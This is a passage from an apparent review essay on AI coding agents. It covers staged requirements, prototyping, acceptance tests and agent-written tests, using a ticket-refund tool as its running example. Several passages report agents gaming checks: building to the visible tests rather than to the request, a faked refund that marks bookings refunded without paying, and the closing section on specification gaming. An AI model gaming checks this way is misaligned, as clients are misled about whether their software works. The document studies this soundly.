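| **Average tokens per run, all models** | 6.9 million | 12.1 million | 17.8 million |

All twelve models passed more tasks when they received the requirements in stages than when they received them all at the start. The average gain was 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 19. This does not show that holding requirements back helps an agent, because staging also gave the agent more sessions. Each new request began another session, so the agent had about three on average, compared with one when it received the full list. The extra sessions gave it more computing time and more chances to revisit its earlier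 work.

Computing time alone doesn't explain the gain well. With staged requests, GPT-6 Astra used more than five times as many tokens and Grok 4.6 only 19% more, yet both gained 9.8 percentage points. The number of sessions could still matter. Feng and colleagues did not test an agent that received the full list and then had two or three more sessions to check its work against the list and continue, so the 11 points measure the benefit of the whole staged procedure, including the extra sessions.

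Feng and colleagues also arranged the stages so that each part came after the parts it depended on. Clients who discover requirements by accident may supply them in a less convenient order. For example, the ticket seller might mention group bookings only after the agent has built every screen around single tickets.

*SWE-Journey* (2026) suggests that the benefit of giving requirements in stages depends on who gives them. Eleven models received either one long prompt containing every requirement or a conversation with one of four simulated clients. Their software passed an average of 60% of the tests for new behaviour after the long prompt, but 22%, 28% and 34% with three of the clients. The models did better than with the long prompt only with the fourth client, a software architect. Agents had to draw the requirements out of these clients, so part of the loss may come from missing information,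 as in Li and colleagues' experiment.

### Requirements the agent could not have guessed

Feng and colleagues reviewed the 147 groups of requirements that came after the first stage of their tasks to see whether a good agent could have worked them out without the client stating them. They judged that 85 depended on information unavailable to the agent earlier. Another 42 followed a direction that earlier requests had suggested, but the agent had enough detail to build the right thing early at little risk in only 16 of these.

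The agents' results fit these judgements. In the groups that depended on new information, the required behaviour already worked before the client asked for it in only one of 956 cases. In the 16 more predictable groups, it already worked in about a quarter of cases. The judgements are somewhat uncertain, because coding agents proposed the labels, one author reviewed them, and only 65 of the 147 groups had high-confidence final labels.

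Once the client stated a requirement that depended on new information, agents built it correctly in their first response 77% of the time. In about a tenth of those cases, though, the work did not meet some other stated requirement.

This supports part of the second premise, because agents can usually act on a requirement that arrives late. It does not show that anyone needed a working version to discover the requirement. Feng and colleagues knew all 85 groups in advance and included them when they gave all the requirements at the start. Similarly, a ticket seller's agent could not guess the festival policy, but the events manager may have known it for years.

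### Reporting what failed

Adding failure reports raised the success rate by another 12 percentage points. An AI model wrote each report in ordinary language, describing up to two problems a user could observe, such as an arrow that stays behind when someone drags a shape. The agents never saw the tests, so they had little opportunity to tailor their code to the tests.

Chance affected many individual results because each condition used a separate run. Of the 732 model-task pairs, 119 failed with staged requests alone but passed in the condition with failure reports, while 28 did the opposite. In 57 of the 119, the successful run never received a failure report, so reports could not have caused those improvements.

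The overall gain still seems real. In the condition with failure reports, 369 runs passed without receiving one, close to the 378 that passed with staged requests alone. The other 363 runs received at least one report, and 100 of them then passed. However, each report also gave the agent another attempt, and nobody tested whether simply telling the agent to check everything again would have helped as much.

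Most individual reports did not lead to a full repair. Only 15.4% of failed stages met all the requirements so far within two corrections. This figure somewhat understates how well agents did, because one unrepaired fault makes every later stage of the task count as failed too. Nine TypeScript tasks account for almost half of the 733 failed stages but only 14 of the 113 repairs. In the other tasks, agents repaired about 26% of failed stages.

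Agents repaired 95 stages with the first correction, but only 18 of the remaining 638 with the second. This suggests that clients may not be able to fix faulty work just by sending it back repeatedly. If the refund tool still pays festival customers too much after one correction, the client may do better to find out why than to repeat the complaint.

In 75% of the failed runs in this condition, the agent either didn't test the part of the software that users interact with or tested a substitute. In one example, an internal routine passed the agent's own test while the live service still behaved the old way. Similarly, an agent could correct the refund calculation and test it thoroughly while the "Refund" button still runs the old code.

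Later changes also broke some finished work. Of the previously working requirements that the researchers rechecked at later stages, 11.4% failed. GPT-6 Astra lost none of its 57, while Grok 4.6 lost 13 of 46. In one Grok run, the agent repaired an early fault in a chat application, then introduced an error that stopped the program from working. It added features for four more stages without fixing the error.

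The 64.1% success rate also depends on unusually careful checking. The tests examined every stated requirement at every stage, whereas a human client reports only the problems they notice. An events manager who tries a festival refund after each change, but never rechecks for double refunds, would give the agent fewer useful reports than it received in FeatureLoop. The benchmark results do not include the time a person would need to check this much.

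### Complete requirements, built in steps

The apparent conflict between the experiments largely disappears once their conditions are set side by side.

| Comparison | Information when work starts | Amount built at once | Failure reports | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues: full instruction or fragments | Complete or partial | A full answer | None | 39% lower with fragments |
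| Li and colleagues: incomplete request or complete requirements (GPT-5.6 Luna) | Partial or complete | The whole project | None | 6% or 75% |
| Wu and colleagues: direct request or longer history | Complete in both | The whole change | None | 78.8% or 78.7% |
| Feng and colleagues: everything at the start or staged requests | Complete or partial | The whole task or one stage | None | 40.3% or 51.6% |
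| Feng and colleagues: staged requests without or with reports | Partial in both | One stage | None or up to two per stage | 51.6% or 64.1% |

Partial information clearly hurt the agent's work when it had to produce a complete result from it. In FeatureLoop, staged requests also gave the agent only partial information, but they left it less to build at once and gave it more sessions. Together, those advantages outweighed any harm from not seeing the later requirements.

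It also matters whether the agent can complete the first request correctly on its own. The first fragment of the snowball problem has no correct answer, because the missing numbers change the result. The first stage of a FeatureLoop task is software that can work by itself, and agents got it working about three-quarters of the time. Asking an agent to "refund single tickets" and later to "now add group bookings" resembles a FeatureLoop task. Asking it to "refund cancelled bookings" and later explaining that "by cancelled I meant cancelled by the organiser" is closer to the snowball problem, because the agent has probably built the wrong thing by the time the second message arrives.

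The most promising approach looks to be for the client to state every known requirement at the start and the agent to build one stage at a time, reporting on each. None of these experiments tested that combination. It is close to the incremental strategy in MIL-STD-498, with room for requirements that the client discovers later. The agent could design the first refund screen with group bookings in mind, and people could try the tool before both were finished. FeatureLoop could test this with few changes, by giving agents the full list in the first message and asking for the stages in turn.

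## Prototypes built to find out what is wanted

In the experiments on staged requests, the researchers knew every requirement before the agents started. Real clients often don't, and the second premise of the cheap-rework argument is that trying a working version will show them what is missing. Software developers have long used prototypes, which are trial versions built to answer a question, for this purpose. The early evidence mostly favours prototypes, but organisations have often put them into real use before anyone made them fit for it.

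### Prototypes and first increments

Kwan and Berry, in *Specify First or Build First?*, sort prototypes by what happens to them. A team discards a throwaway prototype once the requirements have settled, but builds the finished system on top of an evolutionary one. Fisher (1987) also gives computer scientist Christiane Floyd's classification by purpose in *Application Software Prototyping and Fourth Generation Languages*, a report for the US National Bureau of Standards. Exploratory prototypes clarify what users need. Experimental prototypes test whether a proposed solution works before anyone invests heavily in it. Floyd's third class is again the evolutionary prototype.

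| Version | Question | Refund tool | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exploratory prototype** | What do the staff need? | Screens with invented bookings and a "Refund" button that pays nobody | Team usually discards it |
| **Experimental prototype** | Will this solution work? | A script that sends trial refunds to the payment service | Team discards or keeps it |
| **Evolutionary prototype** | What should the tool do next? | A rough but extendable tool that staff try and developers revise | Team grows it into the final tool |
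| **First increment** | Does this part meet its requirements? | Single-ticket refunds, with approval and payment records | Client accepts it and uses it |

A first increment may do less than a prototype, but what it does has to be good enough for real customers. An evolutionary prototype can become an increment by passing the same acceptance tests. A manager who thinks of the first increment as "just a prototype" may not assign anyone to maintain it.

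### What an interview misses

Fisher reprints an argument, made in a 1986 electronic discussion, that users rarely fully know what they need, and that new software changes their work and therefore their needs. Interviews with users can miss requirements for either reason.

Suppose a developer asks the ticket seller's events manager how refunds work. She describes looking up the booking, finding the price and returning the money. She doesn't mention customers who paid partly with gift vouchers, because she deals with them out of habit. When she opens such a booking in a prototype, the tool proposes to refund the whole amount to the customer's bank card. She immediately sees the mistake, which reminds her of a rule she already knew.

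Another requirement might appear only because the tool exists. Once a refund takes seconds instead of ten minutes, two employees may start working through the same list, and each will need to see which bookings the other has opened. An interview about the old routine would probably have missed this, because only one person did the job then.

Reactions to a prototype can also mislead. In Fisher's example, a user demands online access to daily data when a timely summary report would solve the problem. People also react only to what they try, as with double refunds.

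### Early experiments and case studies

In *Prototyping as a Tool in the Specification of User Requirements*, Gomaa and Scott (1981) proposed using prototypes to help write specifications. Fisher summarises the procedure that Gomaa published two years later. The team writes preliminary requirements, and a few developers build a prototype that concentrates on what users see. Users try it in their own workplace, and the developers quickly work in their comments. The team then corrects the written requirements before designing and building the production system in the conventional sequence. Gomaa documented a prototype of a real-time control system for manufacturing, and held that a prototype should cost less than 10% of the full system. This limit is not an estimate of how much rework the prototype will save.

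Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984) compared the two approaches in *Prototyping Versus Specifying*. Seven teams on a graduate course built the same program, an interactive version of Boehm's model for estimating software costs. Four teams submitted a requirements specification in week 3 and a design specification in week 6. The other three wrote no specifications and demonstrated a prototype in week 5. The course leaders commented on the specifications and prototypes, and later rated the finished programs.

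| | Specifying teams | Prototyping teams |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Teams** | 4 | 3 |
| **Students** | 11 | 7 |
| **Average hours per team** | 584 | 325 |
| **Average hours per student** | 212 | 139 |
| **Program instructions per hour** | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| **Higher ratings for** | Functionality, robustness | Ease of use, ease of learning |

The prototyping teams spent about 45% less time and wrote about 40% less code than the specifying teams. Part of the difference in hours comes from the prototyping teams being smaller on average, but each of their students still worked about a third less, without writing code significantly faster. They wrote less code partly because they had a better sense of how much work each feature would take. According to Kwan and Berry, a specifying team would welcome a new feature as "just another sentence in the spec", while a prototyping team would promise it only if time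 allowed.

The specifying teams produced more coherent designs and had less trouble fitting the parts of their programs together. Most students said they would rather maintain one of the prototyped programs, even though they considered the specified ones better designed.

Kwan and Berry point out that the task was largely to design a user interface, which suits prototyping because people can see and try the result. The specifying teams also had two extra documents to write. The experiment provides little evidence about throwaway prototypes. Boutaugh reports in *Prototyping*, a student literature review, that most of the prototyping teams kept their prototypes, which were already 40% to 60% of the size of the final programs.

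A client can use both methods in one project. In a later study, Mathiassen, Seewaldt and a third author found that mixing them gave products at least comparable in quality to those from either method alone.

Evidence from industry is broader but less controlled. Gordon and Bieman (1995), in *Rapid prototyping*, reviewed 39 case studies and found that most had used the approach successfully. Steve McConnell notes in *Rapid Development* that 22 of the cases had already appeared in print, and organisations are more likely to publish successes than failures. In *The Bottom Line on Evolutionary Prototyping*, he reports that case studies showed a 45% to 80% reduction in effort, but warns that total effort can rise if the team neglects design and maintenance.

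Boutaugh counts 22 organisations in the review that mainly used evolutionary prototypes and eight that mainly used throwaway ones. The case studies reported more problems with evolutionary prototypes, but this is weak evidence that keeping a prototype is riskier, because almost three times as many organisations mainly used that kind.

Alan MacCormack and colleagues studied 29 products from 17 Internet software companies in the 1990s. Kwan and Berry report that companies that got market feedback earlier, and those that put more effort into architecture, tended to make products that 14 industry observers judged to be better. The companies estimated afterwards how complete each product had been when customers first tried it, so the timing of the feedback is uncertain. Still, these products had real customers, whose reactions the companies could not know in advance.

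### Brooks changes his mind

The best-known advice on prototypes comes from Brooks, in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975): "Plan to throw one away; you will, anyhow." Anderson's lecture notes on the book, *The Mythical Man-Month (Part 3)* (2000), explain the comparison behind it. Chemical engineers would test a way of desalting water at 10,000 gallons a day before building a plant for 2 million. Brooks thought software teams needed a pilot too, much as Royce had when he advised them to "do it twice".

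In the 1995 anniversary edition, Brooks withdrew the advice. He wrote that its biggest mistake was to assume the waterfall model. A team that followed the advice would complete the whole sequence of phases, learn from the result, and then repeat the sequence. Brooks had come to prefer developing software in increments. His objection applies to a complete first system that took a year to build, but much less to a few trial screens that took an afternoon.

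### How a trial version becomes the real one

Suppose the ticket seller asks for a prototype solely to help choose a layout. The events manager sees a list of real cancellations, presses "Refund" and gets a confirmation, so the tool looks finished to her. Preece, Rogers and Sharp (2002), in *Prototyping to Throw Away*, warn about "invisible" compromises in the software's underlying structure, which a demonstration does not expose.

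Much of what a prototype lacks is not visible on screen. The critics of prototyping whom Fisher cites list security, backups, the transfer of old data, reliability, staff training and documentation. The manager would notice a missing button in seconds, but she would not learn that there is no backup until the server fails.

After the trial, someone asks for money to build the tool properly. By then the trial has used up much of the budget, the evaluation has gone well, and a second version would look the same as the first. Preece and colleagues describe the temptation to deliver the prototype at this point instead of wasting the work. Managers who see prototyping as ordinary development may also refuse to pay for code that the team plans to discard.

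Meanwhile the staff have started using the tool for urgent refunds and stopped updating the old spreadsheet, so taking the prototype away would interrupt their work. Fisher mentions documented cases of users refusing to give up a prototype even though it may have been inefficient or incomplete. The developers now have to repair the prototype while building its replacement, and the repairs are usually more urgent.

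Growing a trial version into the real system can also work well. EDP Analyzer (1981) reported that American Warranty was pleased with its Wang computer system, whose programming aids let it evolve its software with users closely involved in design and evaluation. Boutaugh describes a less successful case, in which a company built a customer advice system on top of a demonstration version and the finished system contained many redundancies.

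A US Navy project shows how a team can keep a prototype in service and still experiment. According to Boutaugh, the contractor BTG first built a series of throwaway prototypes for an ocean surveillance terminal, but these were unstable and hard to manage across several sites. BTG then built a stable evolutionary version as the core and tried out new features in throwaway layers on top of it. This work led to a system that the Navy used during the Gulf War.

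AI coding tools can make the whole progression much faster. Weber's grading system in St. Gallen was ready to mark a real exam after three working days, with Weber reviewing every score. A client in a hurry might skip that review.

### Three candidates in an hour

Prototypes also suddenly became quicker to build in the 1980s, with fourth-generation languages. These combined a database, a screen designer and a report generator, so that office staff could build business programs with little technical knowledge. Fisher wrote that the languages cut the time to build a prototype from weeks or months to days or weeks, which made it much easier to justify throwing one away.

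The same tools also made prototypes easier to keep. Early programs in these languages ran up to ten times slower than conventional ones, so teams had good reason to rewrite them. By 1987 vendors had closed most of that gap, and agencies such as the FBI were running very large systems written in these languages. Fisher concluded that a prototype could perhaps become the delivered system if it met the users' main requirements and nobody objected.

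In the cost model above, an agent builds a version in 0.2 hours, so three candidates for the refund tool take 36 minutes. One might list bookings by event, another might list them by customer, and the third might propose refunds automatically. If the manager spends 15 minutes on each, she can compare all three in 45 minutes and discard two. Several rounds may be worthwhile even when time is short. In *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints*, Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer (2009) found that people who could iterate on a design task under a tight deadline outperformed people who could not.

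Those 15 minutes are enough to choose a layout, but the model allows two to ten hours for deciding whether a version is right. The client still has to do that longer evaluation before putting the winning candidate into service. Comparing candidates can't replace it, because all three may come from the same AI model and lack the same check for earlier refunds.

The third candidate may also come with several hundred passing tests. In 1987 a prototype usually had obvious gaps, such as slow responses or missing functions, that reminded people it was temporary. An agent's prototype may have tidy code, error messages and a manual. But if the agent wrote the tests from the same seven-word request, they cannot cover the voucher rule that the manager has not yet remembered.

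### Discarding, rewriting or accepting

One remedy is to build a prototype that nobody could put into use. Quinn used to teach designers to postpone programming and sketch on paper, because people who start building early have too much invested to throw the result away (*Evolutionary versus revolutionary prototyping*, 2015). That reason is weaker when an agent builds the prototype, since an hour's work is easy to abandon. Paper still has the advantage that no one can mistake it for a finished refund tool.

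But paper is of limited use for finding needs that appear only in daily work, so Gomaa wanted users to try a running prototype at their desks. The ticket seller could give the agent a copy of last month's cancellations but not the password for the payment service. Staff could then work through realistic cases, including vouchers and festivals, without the tool being able to pay anyone. This protects the client better than a warning on the screen, as long as whoever holds the password doesn't hand it over just because the demonstration went well.

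A second remedy is to rewrite the software using what was learned from the prototype. AgileConnection's *Considerations for Developing Prototype Software* recommends replacing every prototype with a robust application before production. The main objection to rewriting has been the expense. Boutaugh cites a bank whose developers spent 75 to 225 hours repeating work from the prototype, making 30% to 90% of their effort redundant. An agent could save developers most of that time.

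Delegating the final program to an agent might remove some of the benefit of prototyping. Berry and Wing (1984) suggested that specifying first and prototyping first both succeed because the developers are thinking carefully about the problem for the second time when they write the final program. If the client just tells an agent to "make this production-ready", no person thinks about the problem again, and the agent may carry the prototype's assumptions into the new code.

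Kwan and Berry describe a project in which Lihua Ou wrote a drawing program for Berry, who had already used prototypes by earlier students. She planned two months for requirements and four for implementation. Berry made her spend almost five months on the requirements, which she wrote as a user manual that went through 11 versions. Design and implementation then took 2.4 months, and she finished on schedule after ten months. The project had only one customer and one developer, so it proves little about larger projects. But Berry had used several prototypes and still had large misunderstandings with Ou, which they found by revising the manual.

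According to the *Standard Guide for Rapid Prototyping of Computerized Systems* (1996), a prototype can serve as the specification for its replacement, but developers commonly ignore robustness and ease of maintenance when they build one. An agent that copies only what the prototype does will copy those gaps. The client should therefore supply a written list as well, covering what the trial revealed and what it left out.

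The third remedy is a separate acceptance standard for production, which applies whether the team keeps the code or replaces it. For the refund tool, someone would test what happens when two employees refund the same booking at once, when the payment service fails halfway through a refund, and when the client has to restore yesterday's records. The client should agree on these checks before the first demonstration, because it is harder to insist on them once staff want to keep the tool.

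This is the most flexible of the three remedies because it lets people keep a good prototype. Preece and colleagues accept that a new kind of product may need to reach the market first in a "good enough" form. Writing the standard takes human time, probably more than the agent needs to build the tool. But for a ticket seller who wants to send real money next week, writing it is a better use of time than comparing a fourth layout.

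## Acceptance tests as the specification

The ticket seller's checks for production, such as testing what happens when two employees refund the same booking, are used to judge whether a finished tool is good enough. If the client writes such checks before anyone builds the tool, they can also serve as the agent's specification, a practice called acceptance-test-driven development. The client and the developers specify each increment fully, as examples a computer can run, just before work on it begins. This approach falls between up-front specification and iterative discovery, because the team settles everything it can about single-ticket refunds today but need not decide anything about group bookings until next week.

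### From tables to scenarios

In 2002 the programmer Ward Cunningham released Fit, the Framework for Integrated Test. With Fit, a client writes examples as rows in a table. For the refund tool, one row might give a ticket price of $100, the event type "festival" and an expected refund of $50. A programmer writes a short piece of code called a fixture that feeds each row to the program. Fit then colours the expected refund green if the program's answer matches and red if it doesn't. The client can read and change the tests without reading code.

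The consultant Dan North arrived at a similar method while teaching test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a small failing test, writes just enough code to pass it, tidies the code and repeats. His students kept asking where to start and what to test. Many of these questions disappeared when he stopped saying "test" and asked them to describe the program's next "behaviour". Late in 2003 he began writing JBehave, a testing tool that used "behaviour" in place of "test". A year later he and the business analyst Chris Matts applied the idea to requirements, using this template: *given* a starting situation, *when* something happens, *then* a certain result must follow. North called the approach behaviour-driven development. Teams usually write these scenarios in a simple language called Gherkin, which several tools can run.

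Gojko Adzic's *Specification by Example* (2011) brought these practices together, drawing on interviews with successful teams. Adzic wanted teams to find the examples in conversation with the client and keep them as documentation that a computer rechecks after every change.

*Behaviour Driven Development Scenario Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) divides the work into discovery, formulation and automation. For the refund tool, the events manager, a developer and a tester would talk through real cancellations. They would then write the cases as scenarios, and the developer would connect each scenario to the tool. Every scenario fails at first, and the increment is complete when all of them pass. The team keeps running them afterward to catch regressions.

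*The Truth about BDD* (Robert C. Martin, writing as Uncle Bob, 2008) calls behaviour-driven development a variation on test-driven development. In test-driven development, a programmer states the requirements of one module as unit tests, while in behaviour-driven development the team writes the requirements themselves in a form rigid enough for a tool to run. A unit test might confirm that a function recognises a booking with an earlier refund, but it would still pass if the "Refund" button never called that function. An acceptance test presses the button and checks whether any money is refunded.

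### Two programs that pass the same scenario

As a scenario, the rule against double refunds could read:

> **Given** a customer has cancelled an $80 booking
> **And** the bank has already paid an $80 refund for it
> **When** an employee requests a refund for that booking
> **Then** the refund tool sends no money

A tool that never pays anyone would pass this test, so the client needs at least one more example, in which a first refund goes through. Two different programs could pass both examples. Program A reserves the booking before it contacts the bank, and sends nothing more for that booking unless the bank rejects the payment. Program B sends nothing if the customer has ever requested a refund before.

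| Situation | Correct result | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank has already refunded this booking | No money | No money | No money |
| Customer has never requested a refund | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Bank rejected the first payment | $80 | $80 | **No money** |
| Customer had a refund for a different booking | $80 | $80 | **No money** |
| Two employees request the first refund at the same moment | $80 in total | $80 in total | **Possibly $160** |

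Only the last three examples distinguish the right program from the wrong one. Anyone can write them without seeing the code, but only if they think of those cases first.

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives a similar criterion for a payment service. Each refund request carries an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when a program resends the request. The service must execute the refund exactly once, however many times it receives the same key, and the refund may be any amount up to the original payment. This prevents double payment when a connection fails and the program retries. But if two employees each refunded $50 of an $80 booking, their requests would have different keys, so both would meet the criterion and the customer would receive $100.

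More examples reduce this problem without removing it. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote 69 programs to one specification, and 48 of them passed all 200 acceptance cases. The researchers then ran those 48 on a million inputs, because a program can pass 200 cases and still fail fairly often. Suppose 1.5% of all inputs make a program fail. If someone picks the test cases at random, the chance that it passes all 200 is:

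**0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 5%**

If a program passes 200 random tests, we can be reasonably confident only that it fails on fewer than about 1.5% of inputs, which could still mean up to 15,000 failures in a million. An experienced person can pick tests that find likely faults much faster than random ones, but those tests don't provide a similar estimate of the remaining failure rate.

### Costs and benefits in human teams

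In *Using acceptance tests as a support for clarifying requirements*, Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues (2009) tested how well students understood written requirements with and without Fit tables. The tables improved understanding and did not take significantly more effort to read. The effort measured does not include writing the tables, which falls to the client and the developers.

Acceptance tests also take work to maintain. Binamungu, Embury and Konstantinou (2018) surveyed 75 practitioners in 26 countries for *Maintaining Behaviour Driven Development Specifications*. Respondents valued better communication and scenarios written in the language of the business, but had the same maintenance problems as with other automated tests. Some teams find it so hard to locate and change the relevant scenarios that they effectively stop changing parts of the system.

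The best-known figures on time and defects come from unit-level test-driven development. In *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development*, Nagappan, Maximilien and colleagues (2008) studied four teams at Microsoft and IBM. Their products had 40% to 90% fewer pre-release defects for their size than similar projects, while the teams estimated that initial development took 15% to 35% longer. The teams were not randomly assigned to the method, and acceptance tests may have different effects. Most of that extra time could disappear when an agent writes the test code in minutes, although people would still need as long to agree on what a festival customer should receive.

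O'Reilly's *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic Development* compares this effort with the rounds of correction that follow a rough request, in which a person has to judge every version. With scenarios, the events manager decides once what should happen after a failed payment, and a computer checks each version against that decision.

This works only if the comparison is automatic. Garg found that reviewers who had a specification to compare the code with did not find more bugs, although they felt more confident and took longer. For the refund tool, a reviewer who is more confident but no better at finding bugs could be more likely to accept faulty code.

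### Agents that write the tests first

North, now Daniel Terhorst-North, and Adzic don't expect agents to make conversation with the client unnecessary. In *Spec-Driven Development Is Back. But Not How You Think*, they consider attempts to go from a specification to a product in one shot doomed. They recommend short feedback loops in which people remain responsible for knowing the business and for whether the software means the right thing. In *What I think so far about Spec Driven Development*, Jeremy Miller (2026) similarly rejects talk of a "Waterfall Renaissance" and treats spec-driven development as behaviour-driven development for the AI era.

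Experiments in 2026 have mostly tested a version that takes less human effort, in which AI models write the tests as well as the code. In *CodeSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent turned each requirement into two sets of checks before coding. One set confirms that the necessary parts of the program exist and are connected, and the other tests what the program does, including at boundaries and after errors. On 200 large programming tasks, the agent's code passed an average of 49.9% of the required tests. With the same model, a method that planned the design in prose reached 46.1%, and Claude Code reached 41.1%. The gain in completed tasks was smaller, with 28 completed by the *CodeSpec* method, 26 by the prose-planning method and 23 by Claude Code.

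*From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) tested several test-first procedures on 20 web applications, and each raised the average score of both coding agents. The benefit depended on interpreting the test results correctly. When the model Qwen3.5 both wrote the code and interpreted the results, it misread some of them, tried to repair things that already worked, and used up its attempts before reaching the real faults. *TDD-Agent* (2026) also reports better results from writing tests first, but many of the remaining failures came from tests that missed a defect.

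Agents need to write tests before they see any code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five models had written for short Python tasks, leaving out the most obvious faults, and then asked the same models for tests. Tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written in a fresh conversation from the task description alone.

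Giving a model the description as well as the code improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average over giving it the code alone. Asking the model to reason first or to check its own tests didn't recover the loss. With self-checking, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests as it did from the description alone, but still detected fewer faults. In many cases the tests ran the faulty code but expected the wrong answer. A refund test with this flaw might check that a festival booking is refunded in full.

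*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains why a second agent may not solve this. A separate testing agent helps only if it doesn't pick up the first agent's misreading from that agent's code, explanations or tests. Two agents running on the same model may also make the same mistake independently because they learned from the same data.

### TestSuiteBench

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) measured how well agents turn a detailed specification into tests. The researchers derived specifications for 165 open-source command-line applications. Each specification covers everything the application's reference tests check and is typically about 5,600 words long. They then made an average of 74 broken copies of each application, with one requirement violated in each copy. An agent received only the specification and had to write a complete set of tests. A valid test passes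 on the original application, and a strong set also fails on the broken copies.

| Agent's model | Broken copies caught | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
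| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

Nearly all the tests written by the best agents were correct, but they left out too much. In one application, a search command has to accept several files, but the broken copy ignored every file after the first. Opus tested the command with two files and caught the fault, while Sol tested it with one and missed it. Similarly, if every test of the refund tool refunds a single booking, the tests would not catch a tool that skips the second booking in a list.

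Unclear specifications don't explain the weak results. When Sol could also run the original application, the share of its tests that were valid rose to 98.4%, but they caught only 38.1% of the broken copies. More reasoning helped somewhat, raising the share of broken copies Sol caught from 31.3% at its lowest reasoning setting to 46.5% at a very high one. The pooled tests from Opus, Sol and Gemini caught 59%, only slightly more than Opus's tests alone.

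These scores probably understate how many ordinary faults the tests would catch. Egashira and colleagues deliberately chose faults that are hard to notice, and 73% of the broken copies fail exactly one reference test. Real faults often affect several behaviours at once. But few clients write a 5,600-word specification, and when the researchers replaced theirs with the developers' own documentation for 30 applications, Sol's share fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

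Even a set of mostly valid tests can reject good work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote tests from specifications, and only 30% to 56% of their whole test sets accepted a correct program written by people. This is compatible with the high validity figures in TestSuiteBench, because one wrong test is enough to reject the program. If each of 20 independent tests has a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. If a test is wrong, an agent that must make every test pass would have to build the mistake into the program.

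Better test scenarios are only part of the remedy. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), agents wrote checks to decide whether a program met its specification. Even when given scenarios that exposed violations, three of the four agents wrote checks that accepted most of the violations. Someone who knows what is needed has to review the expected results as well as the scenarios.

### When 30 days became 90

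Tests that are correct when written can also become wrong later. The Java developer Markus Eisele described a case in the October 2026 podcast episode *Why Passing Tests Can Miss a Changed Requirement*. Working with the coding assistant IBM Bob, he changed a shopping-cart policy in the design from 30 days to 90. The code still used 30, but all the old tests passed, and every requirement's ID still linked it to its design, code and tests.

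Both checks worked as intended. The tests checked that the code used 30, and the links showed which files belonged to the requirement. Neither check compared the 90 in the design with the 30 in the tests, so neither reported the mismatch.

Suppose the ticket seller makes the same change to the period in which customers can claim a refund. One old test says that the tool refuses a claim on day 31, and it passes before and after someone edits the design. The client should change the examples before asking for new code:

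| Claim made on | Old rule: 30 days | New rule: 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Pay | Pay |
| Day 31 | Refuse | **Pay** |
| Day 90 | Refuse | **Pay** |
| Day 91 | Refuse | Refuse |

Under the new expected results, the old code fails on days 31 and 90, so the agent has specific failures to fix. If the client had tested only days 10 and 91, the tests would pass under either rule, and the client could not tell from them whether the agent had made the change.

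North told programmers that when a test fails, they should consider whether the program is wrong or the required behaviour has changed. That advice doesn't help when a policy changes but tests of the old policy keep passing, so a person has to find the examples that contain the old decision.

In *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy*, Eisele recommends discarding most of a written specification once a change ships and keeping lasting rules in tests, database constraints and similar artifacts, to avoid having two descriptions that disagree. His own case also complicates this advice, because if the tests are the only record of the refund period, the client has to be able to read them.

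More rigorous checks leave a similar gap. In the podcast, Eisele describes a stock-keeping example in which a model checker found that two callers could both reserve the last item. A model checker is a program that explores the possible sequences of events in a formal model. The refund tool has the same kind of problem when two employees press "Refund" at the same time, and few people would find every such sequence by writing examples. But the model checker examined the model, not the Java code, so Eisele still needed tests and a review to check that the code matched the model.

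### Who should write which tests

Tests also influence what the agent builds. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to rebuild a data table as a reusable library, while 222 hidden tests checked a demonstration application that was supposed to use the library. The agents could learn the names of failing tests but never saw their code. *Building to the Test* concludes that agents deliver what the client checks instead of what the client requested. Researchers have also measured how much better agents do on visible tests than on held-out ones, so clients should keep some examples back from the agent.

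| Tests | Who writes them | Who decides the expected result | Visible to the building agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main examples of each business rule** | Client, or an agent whose draft the client corrects | Client | Yes |
| **Further combinations, boundaries and failures** | A separate agent that hasn't seen the code | Client, wherever the specification leaves a choice | Mostly |
| **Unit tests** | Building agent | Building agent | Yes |
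| **Final acceptance examples** | Client or an independent tester | Client | No |

The building agent's own tests still give it quick feedback and catch some regressions, but the client shouldn't count them as evidence that the tool meets the need, even though many developers already do. Eisele argues that when a change affects money, security or regulated data, the agent that builds it should not be the only source of its requirements and tests.

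If an agent drafts the client's examples, a person has to compare them with the rules. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) had AI models turn written project instructions into scripts that check whether coding agents follow them, and kept a script only if a second one agreed with it. A manual spot-check found that only 71.3% of the accepted scripts faithfully tested the instruction, so agreement between two scripts is a poor substitute for reading them.

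The events manager doesn't have to read test code to do this. An agent can present the cases as a table with one row per situation and leave the expected refund blank. Filling in 20 blanks takes longer than approving 20 numbers, but it makes her less likely to accept a wrong number out of habit. Before relying on the finished tests, the developers can ask for a copy of the tool without the check for earlier refunds. If every test still passes on that copy, the tests don't yet enforce the rule against double refunds.

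## Whether repeated iteration corrects specification gaming

A team can remove a check from a copy of the refund tool to see whether its tests detect the fault. The third premise of the cheap-rework argument holds only if faults are also detected in ordinary work, where nobody knows in advance what is wrong. In the faked refund from the first section, the tool marks every booking "refunded" but sends no money. Whether another round exposes this depends on who or what judges the result.

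### Three loops

An agent can revise its work in response to tests it can see, comments from AI reviewers, or feedback from a client who uses the result.

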